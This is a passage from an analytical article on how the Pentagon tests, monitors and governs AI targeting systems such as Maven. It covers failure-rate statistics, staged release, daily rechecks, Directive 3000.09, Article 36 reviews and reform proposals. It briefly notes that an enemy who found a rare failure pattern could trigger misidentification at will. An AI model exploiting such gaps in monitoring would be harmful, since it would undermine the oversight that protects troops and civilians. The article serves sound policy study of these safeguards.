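Suppose there is a probability p that any one nomination is a friendly vehicle. If the trials are independent, the probability of n correct nominations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, testers set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Friendly vehicles among 13,000 nominations at that rate |
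|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.13 |

At the pace of the war with Iran (13,000 strikes in 38 days), US forces would need almost two and a half years to strike 300,000 targets.

Even a system that meets the target will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trials without a mistake. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. If it makes exactly one mistake, testers need about 474,000 trials in total to establish the same bound.

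Engineers can run far fewer tests if they know which situations can make the system fail. Suppose it can mistake a friendly truck for a target only when the truck is parked beside an enemy launcher, and that this situation arises in one nomination in 1,000. If 300 tests of that situation produce no mistakes, the failure rate there is below 1 per cent, so the overall rate is below one in 100,000. Random testing would need 300,000 trials without a mistake to give the same bound. But the bound depends on the engineers being right that the mistake can't happen in any other situation.

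### Why a clean record may not hold in combat

The bound applies only if the trials resemble real use. In a test of 300,000 nominations, friendly vehicles might be nearby in 1 per cent of cases. The system would then have had 3,000 chances to make the mistake, so its failure rate near friendly vehicles could be as high as 0.1 per cent. A force that fights alongside more allies than the testers expected will run that risk more often.

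Trials can also be less independent than they look. Testers might take 1,000 video frames of each of 300 vehicles, for a total of 300,000 images. If the errors in frames of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, those images contain about as much information as 600 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then 0.5 per cent, or 500 times the rate testers would calculate if they treated every image as independent.

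A model's failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a model fails on one in 100,000 images in clear air and one in 100 in smoke. If 5 per cent of the test images contain smoke, the measured failure rate is about 0.05 per cent. If half of the images in combat contain smoke, the same model's failure rate is about 0.5 per cent.

Testing each condition separately would reveal the problem with smoke, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain, three sensors and ten types of friendly vehicle make 600 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 180,000 trials, and even if there were no failures, the results would show only that the failure rate in each combination is below 1 per cent.

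Software updates make old test results less useful. The XVIII Airborne Corps improved one algorithm within a 90-day cycle. To check 300,000 nominations in that time, testers would have to review more than 3,300 a day. They can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same images and checking only those where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 500 of 300,000 images, a small team could review those 500 in a few days. This would show what the update changed on the test images, but the new version might still make mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

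Random trials also underestimate the danger from an enemy. A model that fails only on a pattern found in one image in 100,000 would just meet the safety target, but an enemy who discovered the pattern could cause the failure at will.

### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

A simulator can run 300,000 trials cheaply and include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a missile attack on a crowded airbase. But running more trials doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the system fails in 2 per cent of simulated trials, but in 6 per cent when engineers stage 200 of the same scenes in the field. They can use the field results to correct the estimate, but its accuracy then depends mainly on those 200 trials, however many more simulations they run.

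Staged release limits the harm from faults that testing missed. A force can first run the software in shadow mode, where it nominates targets but nobody acts on them. Staff compare the nominations with their own decisions and with what investigators later learn about each object. The force can then give the system to one unit, far from friendly troops, and expand its use only if the error rate stays low. Maven's history supports a gradual approach. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with the Maven Smart System, in August 2020, "did not go especially well". Two years later, the system was central to the corps' targeting.

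Monitoring can reveal a decline in accuracy after release. Suppose staff thoroughly recheck a random 50 of each day's 340 nominations and investigate whenever they find three or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, they will get a false alarm about once every 72 days. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, they have a 46 per cent chance of noticing on the first day and an 84 per cent chance within three days. This method is good at detecting problems that affect many nominations, such as snow or outdated records, but it would almost never catch a fault that occurs once in 100,000 nominations.

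Some military projects may lack such monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that automatically identify targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after release, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain the uncertainty. Ten projects are also too few to represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

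### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements for their development and use. It does not ban any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out in January 2023. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test again after changes that could affect safety. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or prompt its operator for instructions. Commanders and operators must use weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapons' safety rules, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

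The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It does not set a maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough for each weapon.

The strictest requirement is that senior officials review a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis fit that description. The kind of automated weapon with the best-documented record of hitting friendly aircraft can therefore skip the senior review, though it still needs ordinary testing and a legal review.

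Most target recommenders fall outside the senior review because the directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. Even inside a weapon, software that finds, tracks and prioritises targets counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses which ones to attack, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. This exemption relies on the operator's choice being a safeguard, but a hurried approval may not be one.

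The Pentagon's plans could blur this boundary further. In April 2026 it approved a targeting doctrine that describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report on the unpublished text. A system that launched an attack unless someone stopped it would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true of current systems without contradicting the doctrine.

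The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's June order requires a yearly review in addition to the update due in early September. CSIS points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly revisions could keep definitions current, but they could also loosen the rules each year.

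The same order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a demanding goal for a learned model. Testers could measure robustness by using images from terrain, weather and sensors that the developers left out.

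### What lawyers examine under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each member state to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

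Lawyers reviewing a weapon that recognises its own targets can't judge whether it tells soldiers from civilians without the engineers' test results, including error rates for the places where commanders expect to use it. Retraining can change those rates, so a review of one version may not be valid for the next.

Legal reviews protect operators only indirectly. The law of war mostly governs how a force treats the enemy and civilians, and a weapon that sometimes hits its own side is not unlawful for that reason alone. Lawyers have no particular duty to ask about allies, but if they ask for evidence on how well a model recognises civilian vehicles, the same tests may show that it also mislabels allied ones.

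It is also unclear whether a target recommender is a "means or method of warfare" at all. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares autonomous weapons with decision support systems. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, so the main legal question is whether users can foresee and control the weapon's effects. When a decision support system makes the same error, harm occurs only if a person acts on it, and the concern is that people will rely on software for legal judgements they should make themselves. A review of the software alone would miss this reliance, which depends on staffing, time and training.

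### Britain and NATO

Britain belongs to the treaty, so it must carry out Article 36 reviews. Its Ministry of Defence also issued a policy on dependable AI in 2024. The policy covers military AI in general, so it applies to recommenders even though they are not weapons, whereas in America they can escape scrutiny for that reason. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report by the named officials responsible for applying the policy. Making named officials responsible is useful, but it does not show how often a British system mislabels an ally.

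NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing each system within well-defined uses throughout its life. But each member state sets the rules for its own forces, so a coalition could share one target list among armies with different testing standards. NATO does not appear to have published test results for its version of MSS.

### Who does the testing

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether American weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the Pentagon. The armed services still run operational tests through their own agencies, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to check the results while the number of AI projects was growing.

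The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a center Congress had required by law. The underlying rules stayed in place for some time. The Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), issued in June, still lists the 2023 instruction on civilian harm among its references, and the new targeting doctrine covers the subject more fully. Neither document replaces staff who can examine a target, as the cuts to Central Command's team showed before the strike on Minab.

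The office responsible for safe AI is also short of people. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that helps the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

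In GAO's survey, most project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. This may be a good sign, because a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any. According to KJZZ, the guidelines are in a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction, so a team can depart from them without breaking a rule.

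The meaning of "responsible AI" has changed too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Avoiding those restrictions addresses a real worry about suppliers, but it doesn't affect whether a model mistakes an allied launcher for an enemy one.

None of these organisations appears to have published a test report on the current version of Maven. The accuracy figures that news reports repeat are more than two years old and do not include a false-positive rate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which a model fails. The Pentagon could still publish the number of trials, the share that included friendly vehicles and the overall error rates, or give the full results to congressional committees in private.

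The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October 2026, only the Senate's version of the bill included this provision. The command could test systems quickly with the people who will use them, but it would also be judging equipment that it wanted to field, so independent checks on its results would become more important.

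Hegseth's plan, Project Agincourt, aims to create a similar command by October 2027. Its leaders wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is better than approving a weapon on paper, and combat is the most realistic test. But a system can destroy many enemy vehicles and still attack friendly ones unacceptably often. If commanders measure performance only by successful strikes, they may expand such a system before anyone notices the problem. The letter does not give a start date for operational testing.

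### Proposals for reform

Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Such limits also make testing more manageable. If commanders may use a weapon in all four kinds of weather but only in two kinds of terrain, with one sensor and near five types of friendly vehicle, the 600 combinations in the earlier example fall to 40. Testers could then run 15 times as many trials of each. But a war may move somewhere the testers did not cover.

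Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious about decision support systems. They give governments three options: include these systems in existing international talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They consider any of these defensible and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, build on lessons from autonomous weapons, and fund research on what remains unknown. These steps would help establish common terms, but they would not determine how many trials engineers should run.

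Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have proposed more practical measures, including operator qualification, recurring certification and incident reporting. A certificate could cover a particular version of the software, the staff who use it and a set of tasks, and expire when any of these changes or after a fixed period. That would suit Maven better than one approval before release, because its models and users change often. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want the Pentagon to pay for data and evaluation teams at its major commands. These teams could carry out the daily rechecks described above. Owen Daniels, also of CSET, told Military Times that troops need to know a system's limits and recognise when they should not delegate a decision to it.

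Incident reporting could be the cheapest improvement. Attacks on friendly troops are rare, but near misses, such as when a reviewer removes a friendly vehicle from the target list, may be much more common. If there are 100 near misses for every such attack, a force that records them would probably notice a new fault before it killed anyone. Aviation authorities collect similar reports and protect many of the people who submit them from punishment. Without that protection, staff might hide their mistakes, which could make their unit look safer than one that reports honestly.

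The White House's June order defines "AI incident response" to include investigating accidental declines in performance as well as enemy attacks. The published text never uses the term again, so it does not require anyone to report such incidents. A classified annex or later policy might require reporting.

### When delay also costs lives

The military case for speed is strongest when the existing defence is failing. A base under drone attack may lose people every week while officials examine a better system. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delays in delivering software can be as deadly as errors in it. At Dhahran, the correction to the Patriot software arrived after the fatal missile strike.

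Planners can estimate whether a test is worth the delay by comparing the lives it would save with the lives lost while waiting. Suppose a new system would save two lives a month, so a three-month delay for testing would lead to six deaths. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a serious fault that would kill 50 people, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the test would save 0.2 × 0.8 × 50, or eight lives on average, so it is worth the delay. If the chance of a fault is only 10 per cent, the test would save four lives on average, which is too few to justify the delay.

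In September 2026 Hegseth applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. He told commanders in a memo to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and limited legal reviews to ten days once lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services must accept one another's test results and may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" of its counter-drone guidance in November, so some details may have changed.

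Sharing test results avoids waste when the weapon and conditions are the same. But it could be dangerous for a service to use results from a desert base to approve a system for a busy port with friendly helicopters overhead. Machine learning also makes "material change" hard to define, because engineers can retrain a model without visibly changing the weapon. A sensible rule would count retraining as a material change until a comparison with the old version showed otherwise.

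Testing can save a programme time, because finding a fault early is usually quicker than redesigning a weapon that thousands of people already use. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly, and argued that requiring mature technology could help.

Commanders can also reduce the harm from waiting by approving a system for limited use while tests continue. The counter-drone memo allows temporary approvals when early tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A force could do the same with a target recommender by using it at first only where no friendly troops are present and requiring a second source for every nomination.
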